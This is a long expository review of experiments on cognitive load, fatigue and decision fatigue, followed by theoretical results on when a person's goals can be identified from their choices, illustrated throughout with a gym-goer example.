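Cognitive load is easier to test cleanly than tiredness because the experimenter can switch it on and off within minutes. *Taxing Cognitive Capacities Reduces Choice Consistency Rather Than Preference* (Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne, 2018) used an *n*-back task to impose load. In this task, people follow a series of items and report whenever the current one matches the one *n* places earlier. The three experiments covered risky gambles, choices between sooner and later rewards, and strategic games. In all three, load mainly made choices less consistent and left preferences largely unchanged, both for individuals and for the group.

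Drichoutis and Nayga (2018), in *Economic rationality under cognitive load*, found no loss of consistency. In their experiment, 178 Greek students divided points between two accounts, knowing that a random draw would decide which account paid out. Each student did this 60 times with different budgets and exchange rates. Before each decision, 87 students memorized an eight-digit number and the other 91 memorized a single digit.

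Their measure of consistency comes from revealed preference theory. Someone who picks bundle A when they could have afforded B should not later pick B when A is cheaper. If a person's choices never contradict each other in this way, directly or through a chain of other choices, some stable set of preferences can explain them all. An index measures how far the analyst would have to shrink the budgets to remove any contradictions. An index of 1 means there are none, and simulated people who chose at random averaged 0.78. The students averaged 0.939 under high load and 0.927 under low load, so consistency was slightly higher under high load rather than lower, and the difference was well within chance.

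The load did impair arithmetic, with students solving 39% of multiplication problems under high load and 56% under low load. But memorizing a number may have interfered very little with dividing the points. Under high load, students recalled the number after 37% of the budget decisions but only 9% of the multiplications. Drichoutis and Nayga suggest that clicking on a budget line added little to the burden on memory. The students also had no time limit.

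The two measures of consistency also differ. The revealed-preference index weights each contradiction by the money it wastes, so a small slip along a budget line hardly lowers it. The noise parameter that Olschewski and colleagues estimated is more sensitive, because it reflects any tendency to choose the slightly worse of two options. The index also would not detect a change in tastes. Each student had only one level of load, so someone who became more cautious for all 60 decisions would still look perfectly consistent. Drichoutis and Nayga therefore checked risk preferences separately and found no effect of load on those either.

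Dominiak and Duersch (2024), in *Choice under uncertainty and cognitive load*, found that people under load were less likely to choose a lottery that was at least as good as the alternative in every respect, but had no more trouble than usual picking the larger of two certain payments. If this is right, a single β for all choices made under load is too crude, since load would matter more for a choice that requires some reasoning than for one between gym and couch.

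### Does load make people cautious or impatient?

*The Effect of Cognitive Load on Economic Decision Making* (Deck and Jahedi, 2015) is the best-known evidence for a change in preference. People holding eight digits in memory became more risk averse and more impatient about money, but they were no more impatient about consumption goods and no more likely to choose unhealthy snacks. Much of the effect came from people whose arithmetic suffered most under load.

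The result has not replicated well. *The effect of cognitive load on economic decision-making* (Ball, Katz and colleagues, 2022) repeated the first of Deck and Jahedi's two experiments with the original software and reported results for 198 people.

| Effect of high load, in percentage points | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Correct arithmetic answers | −12.2 | −6.9 |
| Choosing the gamble over a sure amount | −5.4 | −0.5 |
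| Choosing the earlier payment | −4.1 | −0.7 |

Only the effect on arithmetic was statistically significant in the replication. The last row unexpectedly shows greater patience, since people chose the earlier payment less often. Deck and Jahedi found greater impatience only in their second experiment, and they attributed the reversal to the hypothetical payments used in the first.

The replication's risk data look more like noise than caution. Load lowered the share of risky choices from 61.4% to 56.8% for gambles involving gains and raised it from 44.6% to 48.3% for those involving losses. Both shares moved toward 50%, as they would if people were making more mistakes. Neither change was significant in the regressions that allowed for differences between people, so this is a hint at most. The choices about time don't fit this explanation as well. People chose the earlier payment about a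 third of the time, so noise should have made that choice more common, but in the original experiment it became less common under load.

*The Effects of Different Cognitive Manipulations on Decision Making* (Deck, Jahedi and Sheremeta, 2017) gives better evidence of increased caution. It compared the effects of digit memorization, dot patterns, a 3-back task and time pressure on the same people. Memorizing digits and doing the 3-back task both made people more risk averse, and time pressure had a larger effect. None of these manipulations changed how people divided money between themselves and someone else.

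Noise could still explain some of the apparent shift toward caution. In the standard problems, the gamble was worth $0.50 to $2 more on average than the sure payment. Anyone who usually took the gamble would look more cautious if they started choosing at random. As a check, the experiment included a gamble that paid more than the sure amount whether the person won or lost. Time pressure increased mistakes on these control problems, so it clearly added noise. Deck and colleagues report no such increase with the memory tasks, which counts in favor of a real shift toward caution. But the control gamble was better by $4.50 on average, so moderate noise might affect the close choices without causing many mistakes on such an easy one.

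Dominiak and Duersch survey other studies of cognitive load, some of which found that it increased risk aversion, one that it decreased it, and several that it had no significant effect. In two of the studies that found an increase, it was significant when one option was a sure payment but not when both were risky. People under load might therefore choose whatever is easiest to evaluate. Olschewski and Rieskamp tested this idea for time pressure and found that people did not systematically favor the easier gamble.

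A modeler should let load lower β and start by assuming that goals stay the same. The model can also include a shift in risk preference, with a prior centered on zero, if the data contain enough different gambles to estimate it.

### Fatigue as a rising cost of effort

*Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice* (Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2021) studied fatigue with a grip sensor. In each of 216 trials, a person chose between resting for one credit and squeezing the sensor for 6, 8 or 10 credits. The squeeze took 30%, 39% or 48% of the person's maximum force, held for 3 seconds out of 5. The analysis covered 36 people, who did the task in a brain scanner.

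Before the scan, participants made similar choices knowing that they would have to carry out only a random 10% of them. This involved so little squeezing that fatigue could hardly build up, and they accepted each of the offers later used in the scanner at least 95% of the time. In the scanner, they had to carry out every choice, and they gradually began to turn down offers they had readily accepted before, especially the hard ones.

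The model has two kinds of fatigue. Recoverable fatigue ($RF$) rises with effort and falls with rest, while unrecoverable fatigue ($UF$) only rises. Both make effort more costly:

$$SV_t = R_t - (RF_t + UF_t)\,k\,E_t^2$$

$SV_t$ is the value of working on trial $t$, $R_t$ is the reward level, $E_t$ is the effort level, and $k$ measures how much the person dislikes effort when fresh. After a squeeze, both kinds of fatigue increase:

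$$RF_{t+1} = RF_t + \alpha E_t, \qquad UF_{t+1} = UF_t + \theta E_t$$

Here $\theta$ is the rate at which unrecoverable fatigue builds up, not the noise in the gamble model. After a rest of length $T$, only recoverable fatigue changes:

$$RF_{t+1} = RF_t - \delta T$$

Each kind of fatigue starts at 0.5, and $RF$ can't fall below that. Resting is worth 1, so the log-odds of working are $\beta(SV_t - 1)$.

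The table shows one person who gets the least attractive offer, 6 credits for 48% of maximum force, seven times in a row. In the model, this offer has reward level 4 and effort level 4. The parameters are invented: $k$ = 0.1, β = 2, $\alpha$ = 0.05 and $\theta$ = 0.005, with each rest reducing recoverable fatigue by 0.25.

| Trial | Recoverable fatigue | Unrecoverable fatigue | Value of working | Chance of working | Choice |
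|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.40 | 94% | Work |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 2.05 | 89% | Work |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 1.70 | 80% | Work |
| 4 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 1.34 | 67% | Rest |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 1.74 | 82% | Rest |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 2.14 | 91% | Rest |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 2.30 | 93% | |

Three rests undo nearly all of the effect of three squeezes. After 50 squeezes at this level, unrecoverable fatigue reaches 1.5, and the person accepts the offer only 40% of the time even after a long rest. They would still accept 10 credits for the lightest squeeze more than 99% of the time. Noise couldn't produce this combination, because it would never reduce the acceptance rate below 50% for an offer that the person values more than rest.

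The full model predicted people's choices better than versions with only one kind of fatigue or none, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. In a separate experiment, 40 people squeezed or rested as instructed and rated their tiredness after each trial. The full model also matched these ratings best, although it was built to explain choices.

Müller and colleagues did not fit a model in which fatigue makes choices less consistent. They estimated the consistency parameter, β, before the main task and then held it fixed, so their model comparison left out the most obvious alternative. They have a good argument against that alternative, because the size of the reward and the effort still strongly affected choices in the last 27 trials, which would be surprising if people had begun to choose at random. But choices could have become somewhat noisier as effort cost rose, and the fitted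 fatigue parameters would have included that effect.

"Unrecoverable" means only that short rests didn't help during about an hour of scanning. The experiment doesn't show what a night's sleep would do, and Müller and colleagues acknowledge that boredom might explain part of the slow decline. The more recent *Computational signatures of exertion and rest underlie moment-to-moment dynamics of subjective perceptions* applies the same approach to how effortful a squeeze feels, as well as how tired it leaves people.

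It is less clear that mental work has the same effect. *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making* noted in 2018 that researchers had found a reduced preference for effort after sleep loss and physical fatigue, but not yet after mental work. The experiment with the long laboratory task from the previous section doesn't settle this because it measured performance on a second task, and people can do worse because they choose less carefully or because they no longer think care is worth the effort. The finding that people settle on an answer with less evidence after a very demanding task fits both explanations.

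Judging by the grip model, fatigue should multiply the gym-goer's effort cost instead of taking a fixed amount off every active option. Doubling the effort cost of a workout from 1.5 to 3 cuts its advantage from 2 to 0.5. The same doubling would take only 0.3 off the advantage of a short walk with a benefit of 1.8 and an effort cost of 0.3. A tired person might well skip the gym and still take the walk. An observer who subtracted 1.5 from both options would put the walk's advantage at 0 instead of 1.2.

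### Unable or unwilling?

If fatigue adds an effort cost, a large enough reward should overcome it. In the gym example, offering the tired person a treat worth 1.5 units brings attendance back to 88%. If fatigue lowers β to 0.25 instead, the treat has to be worth 6 units to have the same effect. If fatigue sets a hard limit, such as the weight someone can lift at the end of a day, no reward can overcome it.

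The grip experiment suggests that fatigue changes effort cost. People who chose to squeeze reached the required force more than 96.8% of the time on average, at every level of effort, so they were turning down work they could do. The success rate may slightly overstate their ability, because people attempted only the squeezes they had chosen and may have declined the ones they expected to fail. But the required force was at most 48% of their maximum, and late in the task, higher rewards still made them more willing to work.

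The previous section described tired people who did better when they were offered a good incentive or knew they were nearly finished. They still had the ability to do well, which also suggests that fatigue raises effort cost.

Cognitive load looks more like a limit. Drichoutis and Nayga offered students €9 for recalling a number they had been asked to memorize, more than for solving an arithmetic problem correctly. Students still recalled only 34% of the numbers under high load, compared with 98% under low load. Ball and colleagues offered $22, and participants recalled 36% of the eight-digit numbers. Neither experiment varied the payment, and both paid for only one randomly chosen task, so a larger or more certain reward might have helped a little. But people who are holding eight digits in memory have less capacity for anything else, however much they want to do well.

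A cost and a limit can also combine. Economists who study *rational inattention* assume that thinking is costly and that people do as much of it as the decision deserves. With $\lambda$ for the cost of information and $p_0(a)$ for how often the person chooses option $a$ by default, the theory gives

$$P(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\exp(V(a)/\lambda)}{\sum_{a'} p_0(a')\exp(V(a')/\lambda)}$$

This is the Boltzmann model with β equal to 1/λ and a pull toward habit. Suppose a person goes to the gym 30% of the time by default. With λ = 1, the gym's advantage of 2 units raises attendance to 76%. If tiredness raises λ to 4 and the default stays the same, attendance falls to 41%. So when thinking takes more effort, choices become less consistent, but they drift toward the person's usual behavior rather than toward 50%.

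### Decisions over a working day

Field studies seem to show this drift in professionals. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* describes work by Linder and colleagues, who found that primary care doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on. The usual explanation is that a prescription is the easy way to end an appointment. Other researchers have reported similar patterns in hospital hand washing and parole decisions.

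But many things besides tiredness change with the time of day. Patients who come in late may be sicker, and a scheduler may put certain cases at certain times. Researchers can also choose the explanation after seeing the data. If doctors had prescribed fewer antibiotics in the afternoon, researchers could have called that decision fatigue too, by arguing that doing nothing is easier.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, avoided most of these problems. They registered their analysis before they had access to the data, which covered 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen. Nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 in the morning, 19.3% at around 6 in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight, which at first sight looks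 like decision fatigue.

The main comparison used afternoons when two shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had been working for 6.5 hours on average, and those on the afternoon shift for about half an hour. Both groups took calls from the same queue at the same time, so their callers should have been similar on average. If fatigue makes people rely on defaults, the morning nurses should have given their usual rating for each type of complaint more often. If it makes people more cautious, they should have given higher ratings.

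Neither effect was large enough to matter. In 9,648 calls, the morning nurses rated urgency 0.05 standard deviations higher (interval −0.002 to 0.102), and their odds of giving their usual rating were 1.07 times as high (interval 0.94 to 1.20). A second comparison, of calls before and after breaks, showed small differences in the opposite direction.

Andersson and colleagues overstate the evidence against decision fatigue when they report that the data were at least 22 times more likely under no effect than under fatigue in all four tests. They used a statistical prior under which enormous effects were plausible, so any small effect looks like evidence for no effect. With a prior scaled to the effect they had planned to detect (*d* = 0.20), the urgency ratings in the overlapping shifts give odds of roughly 1.4 to 1 in favor of fatigue, which is practically neutral. The intervals are a better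 guide, and they rule out an effect of 0.20 but not one of 0.05.

The result is also weaker evidence about noise than it might seem. Noisier nurses would give their usual rating less often, while nurses who saved effort would give it more often, so both effects could be present and cancel out. No one measured how tired the nurses were, and software guided them through the calls.

Nurses have to answer the next call, whereas the gym-goer can stay on the couch. If fatigue mainly makes people unwilling to start something hard, it should affect an evening choice about exercise much more than decisions that are part of someone's job. The Swedish data therefore don't justify leaving fatigue out of the gym model, though they are a good reason not to assume that tired people judge everything badly.

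### Where each state probably enters

Long mental work is the hardest case to model because the experiments show that it can affect behavior but not how. Until there is better evidence, the model should allow for both a higher effort cost and a lower β after a long day of mental work. It should also allow for shallower planning, though none of these experiments measured how far ahead people planned.

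| State | Likely point of entry | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | Lower choice consistency | Moderate: three experiments by Olschewski and colleagues support it, but Drichoutis and Nayga found no loss |
| Cognitive load | More caution or impatience | Weak: mixed results for caution, and contradictory ones for impatience |
| Time pressure | Lower choice consistency, with some use of simpler rules | Moderate: two experiments that modeled taste and noise together |
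| Physical fatigue | Higher effort cost | Good for gripping over about an hour, though without a test against rising noise |
| Long mental work | Higher effort cost, lower consistency or both | Moderate for an effect on performance, weak for how it arises |
| Hours into a nursing shift | Little change in trained judgments | Good evidence against a large effect, from one workplace |
| Brief self-control | Little or no change | Strong: the large replications found effects of 0.10 or less |

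## What choices alone can and cannot reveal

The gym-goer attends on 62% of tired evenings, and two of the explanations in the previous section fit that figure equally well. Either tiredness lowers choice consistency (β) from 1 to 0.25, or it makes exercise take 1.5 more units of effort. An observer who knows on which evenings the gym-goer was tired can tell these apart by making one option more attractive, for instance with a treat at the gym or a better film at home.

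Suppose a treat raises the gym's advantage for a rested person from 2 units to 4. If tiredness only adds noise, the tired person's log-odds of going are 0.25 × 4 = 1, and they go 73% of the time. If tiredness instead adds an effort cost, the log-odds are 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, and they go 92% of the time. If a good enough film lowers the gym's advantage to 0, the tired person goes 50% of the time under the noise explanation and 18% under the effort-cost explanation.

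| Gym's advantage when rested | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Tired, with more noise | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| Tired, with a higher effort cost | 18% | 62% | 92% |
| Tired, with a stronger wish to rest | 18% | 62% | 92% |

The observer doesn't even need to know what the treat is worth. Let $L_R$ be the log-odds on rested evenings and $L_T$ the log-odds on tired evenings with the same offer. If tiredness changes choice consistency from $\beta_R$ to $\beta_T$ and adds $k$ units of effort cost, then

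$$L_T = \frac{\beta_T}{\beta_R}\,L_R - \beta_T k$$

Plotting the log-odds when tired against the log-odds when rested for several offers gives a straight line. The slope shows how much consistency has fallen, and the intercept reflects the added cost. Pure noise gives a slope of 0.25 and an intercept of 0, while pure effort cost gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1.5. With a mixture of the two, such as β at 0.5 and 1 unit of added cost, the tired person still goes 62% of the time at the usual stakes, but 38% and 82% at the other two.

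This test works only if the treat is worth the same to a tired person as to a rested one, which might not be true of a free massage. With a suitable treat or film, only about 17 tired evenings with the good film would usually be enough to distinguish pure noise from pure effort cost.

### A stronger wish to rest

The last row of the table describes someone whose goals change. When tired, they value an evening on the couch 1.5 units more than usual. With $B$ for the gym's benefit and $c$ for its usual effort cost, and the couch worth 0 when rested, the log-odds under a higher effort cost and under a stronger wish to rest are

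$$\beta\,[\,B - (c + 1.5)\,] \quad\text{and}\quad \beta\,[\,(B - c) - 1.5\,]$$

These are the same number for every value of $B$, so no treat or film will separate them.

Adding another option, such as the cinema, helps a little. Someone who specifically wants the couch should be as willing as ever to choose the gym over the cinema, whereas a higher effort cost would make them less willing. But the tired person may instead want to avoid exertion. That desire would count against the gym by the same 1.5 units as the higher effort cost, so the two explanations would again predict the same choices.

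Choices alone also cannot show whether fatigue makes a person's decisions noisier or weakens all their preferences equally. A tired person who cares a quarter as much about everything, including treats and films, behaves exactly like one whose preferences are unchanged but whose β has fallen from 1 to 0.25.

The explanations of a tired evening therefore differ in how far an observer can separate them:

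- **Varied stakes are enough** to separate a loss of consistency from a shift in value, provided the observer knows which evenings were tired ones.
- **Added assumptions about the hidden state are necessary** when the observer has no such record. Attendance of 64.8% fits someone who is tired on 90% of evenings and goes on 62% of them. It fits equally well someone who is tired half the time and goes on 42% of those evenings.
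- **No choice data are enough** when the explanations differ only in what they call a goal, as a higher effort cost and a wish to avoid exertion do.

The last kind of difference can still affect what an assistant should do. Suppose coffee would remove the person's tiredness. If tiredness is an obstacle, giving them coffee helps them do what they wanted all along, but if tiredness changes what they want, the assistant is replacing one goal with another.

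### Any goal fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann proved how severe this problem is when the observer assumes nothing about the planner. Their observer already knows the person's exact policy in every situation and exactly how the environment works, so watching the person for longer would teach it nothing.

A planner $p$ can be any function from reward functions to policies, and a pair $(p, R)$ of planner and reward function fits a person if $p(R)$ is the policy $\pi$ that the person follows. The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns that policy, which proves the theorem. Someone with this planner would go to the gym on the same evenings whether they loved it or hated it.

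Choices alone rule out no goals, and an assistant can't guard against large losses by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from earlier work on corrupted rewards, where *regret* means the value lost compared with the best possible policy. Whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function that fits the person's behavior would give it at least half the largest possible regret.

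Some of the fitting pairs are degenerate, in that they add nothing to a description of the behavior:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always returns $\pi$. The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner is greedy, meaning that it picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The person wants to do exactly what they do, and every evening on the couch is a success.
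- The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The person always does what they least want to do.

Another pair is more troubling because it needn't be degenerate. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ would do with $-R$. If $(p, R)$ fits, then so does $(-p, -R)$, in which the person has the opposite goals. In the gym example, this is someone who *dislikes* the gym by 2 units and has a β of −1, so they usually choose the worse option. Their log-odds of going are (−1) × (−2) = 2, and they go 88% of the time. If the values of the treat and the film also change sign, this person matches every rested figure in the table, and a suitable negative β matches the noisy tired figures.

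### Why simpler explanations don't help

The natural reply is that these explanations are silly and an observer should prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair.

Applying the planner to the reward in a fitting pair produces the policy and takes very little code, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so their complexity is within a small constant of that of the simplest fitting pair. Reversing the signs of a planner and a reward also takes very little code, so a sensible account of someone's goals and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

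The size of the constant depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is a single symbol and everything else is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express basic operations briefly, which seems fair. They also show that simplicity still doesn't identify the true pair when a program's running time counts toward its complexity.

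They also argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is *more* complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify the size of every bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgments about rationality that vary between cultures and even within one person. This claim is a conjecture and the weakest part of the case, because if people's behavior really does come from comparing outcomes, goals plus a planner might be the shortest description of it. A simplicity prior usually halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit, so a degenerate pair 10 bits longer than the reasonable one would get about a thousandth of its weight.

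That wouldn't help much with the opposite goals, though, because a pair of minus signs adds so little complexity. Excluding them requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as a goal and what counts as an error. One example is "People choose better options more often than worse ones." It requires β to be positive, which rules out the person who hates the gym and keeps going. No record of choices could confirm this assumption, even though it sounds like an ordinary fact about people, because the person with opposite goals would leave the same record. People agree fairly often about what others want and when others are being irrational, which, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, means that they must already share assumptions of this kind.

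Examining how a person reasons might reveal goals that their behavior doesn't. Suppose Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She might want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Someone who could read Alice's thinking as a program could tell these motives apart by the different calculations behind them, as long as a variable labeled "chance of winning" actually represented that chance. Working out what the parts of a brain represent is itself a hard problem.

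### How much a restricted planner recovers

The theorem needs a planner that can be anything at all, and few observers believe that people are like that. Each restriction on the planner lets the observer recover something. In the gym example, where the log-odds are 2 when rested and 0.5 when tired:

| What the observer assumes about the planner | What the choices then reveal |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann, with β = 1 every evening | The gym is worth 2 more when rested and 0.5 more when tired |
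| Boltzmann, with the same unknown positive β every evening | The gym's advantage is four times as large when rested |
| Boltzmann, with a positive β that may change with tiredness | The person prefers the gym on both kinds of evening |
| Boltzmann, with a β of either sign | Only that the person isn't indifferent |
| Anything | Nothing |

The theorem is therefore a poor reason to give up on inferring goals. It is a good reason to ask which line of the table an inference relies on. Most published methods use one of the first two, and fatigue is exactly the sort of thing that could make both of them wrong. (Varied stakes improve the third line, since the observer can then measure how much β has changed.)

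When choices have later consequences, they do not fully determine the reward function, even in the case on the first line. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) starts from an earlier result about people who discount *exponentially*, meaning each extra period of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by the same factor $\gamma$. If the observer knows $\gamma$ and β, Boltzmann choices determine the reward function up to *potential shaping*, a change that lowers the value of every option in a situation by the same amount. This does not affect advice in that environment, because the best option in each situation stays the same.

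### The unused gym membership

Experiments suggest that *hyperbolic* discounting often describes people better than exponential discounting does. A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward $t$ periods away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, and their preferences can reverse as time passes.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a gym membership, taking $k = 1$. Buying it is worth −1, exercising is worth −16, the later benefit is worth 30, and going home is worth 0. Before buying, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once at the gym, they value exercising and its later benefit at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

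What the person does about this depends on how well they know themselves. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naive* person doesn't expect to change their mind, so they buy the membership and then go home. A *sophisticated* person expects this and never buys the membership.

The next comparison is between two naive people, both with a β of 1. One has the goals just described. The other likes owning a membership and mildly enjoys exercising, but has a bad knee that hurts afterward.

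| | Buying | Exercising | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the benefits | −1 | −16 | +30 |
| Has a bad knee | +1 | +2 | −6 |

At the gym, exercising is worth 2 − 6/2 = −1 to the person with the bad knee, the same as to the other person. Before buying, their best plan is to get the membership and go home, which is worth 1, the same as the other person's best plan. Both people buy the membership 73% of the time and then exercise 27% of the time. But an adviser who gives later outcomes their full weight would tell the other person to exercise, for a total of 13, and the person with the bad knee to go home, because exercising would lower their total from 1 to −3.

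The observer in this example knows exactly how both people discount and that both are naive, but still can't tell which advice to give. Skalse and Abate proved that the same problem arises in almost any environment where people's choices affect what happens next. For every reward function, there is another that produces the same behavior but different best actions under exponential discounting. The main exception is when people's own discounting treats a one-period delay the same way exponential discounting does.

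This result covers behavior in only one environment. Offering these two people the later outcome without the exercise would distinguish them, because the first would accept and the second would refuse.

The result also applies to tired people who don't plan as far ahead. Skalse and Abate treat limited planning as a form of discounting in which rewards up to $n$ steps away get full weight and later ones get none. The same equation therefore describes someone too tired to think past tonight and someone who, tonight, doesn't care about tomorrow. Varying the timing of a treat can show that a tired person responds less to later rewards, which a greater aversion to effort wouldn't explain. But it can't show whether they failed to foresee those rewards or didn't want them.

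### What econometricians can recover

Economists face a more practical version of this problem when they study why people retire, change jobs or stay in school, because important influences on these decisions are missing from their data.

*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows what an analyst must assume to infer people's values from their choices when no lasting influence is hidden. In its model, each option has a value that depends on the recorded situation, plus a random shock each period. Once the analyst fixes the distribution of the shocks, the discount factor, and the present and future value of one reference option, only one set of values for the other options fits the data. Different assumptions would give a different set that fits equally well.

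For the gym-goer, the couch would be the obvious reference option, with a value of 0 every evening. But fixing its value rules out in advance that tiredness makes the couch more appealing. If a tired person values the couch 1.5 units more, the analyst will find that the gym has become 1.5 units worse. Fixing the distribution of the shocks has a similar effect. It keeps β the same every evening, so the analyst must interpret the 62% as meaning that the gym is worth only 0.5 units more than the couch, even if the person was merely choosing more carelessly. Magnac and Thesmar acknowledge that even more would remain undetermined if the shocks could vary with the situation.

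Magnac and Thesmar cite a proof by the economist Charles Manski that any model in which people plan ahead has an equivalent with a greedy planner, who ignores the future. Choices alone can't distinguish a farsighted person who puts up with the gym for its later benefits from a shortsighted one who enjoys it.

To separate these two, Magnac and Thesmar use an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that some variable affects one part of the model and not another. The analyst needs two situations in which an option has the same current value but leads to different futures. Suppose each gym visit in some months earns a discount on next year's insurance. If the person goes more often in those months, the analyst can use the increase to infer how much weight they give to the future.

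Hidden differences between people make the problem harder. Magnac and Thesmar showed that when there are two hidden types of people, the observed choices are consistent with almost any behavior by one type. To recover people's values over three periods, the analyst has to assume that a person's type adds a constant to an option's value and eventually stops mattering. The analyst also has to know the share of people in each type.

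Later work tries to recover only how often each type chooses each option, not each type's values. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, showed that three periods of data can be enough for this. There must be at least as many distinct recorded circumstances as types, and changes in circumstances must affect the types differently. If past choices influence present ones, the method needs six periods.

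Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification Of Mixtures Of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, found a gap in the six-period result. That result can identify two types among people who went to the gym last time and two among people who stayed home, but it doesn't show which type in one group corresponds to which type in the other. Higgins and Jochmans match the types by following possible sequences of choices from one situation to another, and they need only four periods.

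A fixed type could represent someone who is always tired, but modeling temporary tiredness requires a hidden state that changes over time. *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables* (Hu and Shum, 2008) allows the state to change and to depend on what the person did before.

| Source | What is hidden | Periods of data | What the method recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
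| Magnac and Thesmar | Only passing shocks | 2 | The value of each option, given the reference option, shocks and discount factor |
| Kasahara and Shimotsu | A fixed type | 3, or 6 if past choices matter | How often each type chooses each option |
| Higgins and Jochmans | A fixed type | 4 | The same, with types matched across situations |
| Hu and Shum | A changing state | 5, or 4 if the process is stable | How often people choose each option in each state, and how the state changes |

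A state that nobody recorded can be inferred from how long its effects on choices last. Suppose the gym-goer is tired half the time, and each evening has a 90% chance of being in the same state, tired or rested, as the one before. They go to the gym 75% of the time overall, but 77% of the time after a gym evening and 70% after a couch evening. Simple habit could produce the same pattern, but its effects would fade faster. The correlation between choices on consecutive evenings is about 0.07 in both cases. For choices two evenings apart, it is still 0.06 if tiredness is the cause, but only 0.005 if habit is. These methods therefore need data from several periods.

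These correlations are very small. Detecting the one between neighboring evenings would take about 1,500 evenings, or more than four years of records from one person. Economists get around this by following thousands of people for a few periods each, which requires assuming that those people are alike or belong to a small number of types. A model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its parameters, but a single person's gym record is far too short to approximate unlimited data.

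Hu and Shum also require the record to contain enough information about the hidden state. They illustrate this with a well-known model in which a bus depot manager decides each week whether to replace an engine, and the mileage is recorded. A hidden state such as bad roads can satisfy their conditions because it changes how far the buses travel. A hidden state that affects only how much the manager wants to replace an engine does not, because after a replacement the next mileage reading would be equally likely whatever the hidden state was.

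This doesn't prove such a state is unrecoverable. If tiredness has only two levels, a record of gym and couch evenings may be enough. If it varies continuously, a yes-or-no record can't meet their conditions, and the observer would want to measure something else that tiredness affects, such as response times.

Even if this succeeds completely, the observer learns only that the person has one state in which they go 88% of the time and another in which they go 62% of the time. The observer still can't tell whether the second state is tiredness or something else, such as interest in a television series. To get from these percentages to values, Hu and Shum assume, as Magnac and Thesmar do, that the shocks and the discount factor are known and that one option is worth 0 in every state.

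### Hours since the last break

An observer can use an exclusion restriction to connect the hidden state to tiredness. This requires a variable that changes how tired the person is without changing what they want. Hours since their last break is a plausible candidate.

Suppose the person is tired on 30% of evenings when their last break was two hours ago and on 90% when it was six hours ago. Averaging the attendance rates of 62% when tired and 88% when rested in those proportions gives attendance of 80.3% after two hours and 64.8% after six. This 15.5-point difference comes from a 60-point difference in how often the person is tired, so tiredness must lower attendance by 15.5 / 0.6, or about 26 points. The observer can then solve for the original 88% and 62% without knowing which evenings were tired ones. However, the observer must already know the 30% and 90% figures, perhaps from a few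 weeks in which the person kept notes. Without them, the observer learns only that attendance falls as the time since the last break increases.

The calculation goes wrong if long stretches without a break also change how much the gym is worth that evening. People tend to skip breaks before a deadline, when they may have work to finish at home. Suppose this makes the gym worth half a unit less on the six-hour evenings, whether or not the person is tired. Attendance on those evenings drops to 53.2%. An observer who attributes the whole drop to tiredness would conclude that the person goes 94% of the time when rested and 49% when tired. The apparent effect of tiredness on the log-odds of going nearly doubles, from 1.5 to 2.8, and the gym seems to be worth 2.7 units to a rested person instead of 2.

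The person's plans can also mislead us in the opposite direction. Someone determined to exercise might work through their afternoon break to leave on time, which would make long hours appear to increase attendance. Assigning breaks at random would solve both problems, but it wouldn't help if the break itself affected the decision to exercise, for example if the person used it to go for a run or eat a large meal that made exercise unappealing.

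The restriction requires that a break not change the person's goals, and it can fail in one way that no experiment can detect. If tiredness makes effort harder, a break leaves the person's goals unchanged. If tiredness instead strengthens the person's wish to avoid exertion, a break weakens that wish and so changes a goal. Attendance is the same in both cases, so whether the restriction holds depends on what the observer counts as a goal.

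## Collecting data that separate goals from capacity

Suppose tiredness cuts the gym-goer's choice consistency (β) from 1 to 0.25. They might be deciding hastily, or deciding carefully but thinking less clearly. Both explanations predict the same choices, whatever treats or films the observer adds, but very different decision times. An app that displays the question "gym tonight?" can easily record those times.

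### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists often describe a quick choice between two options with the *drift-diffusion model*. The person starts undecided and accumulates evidence until they have enough to choose. After time $\tau$, the evidence is

$$E(\tau) = v\tau + B(\tau)$$

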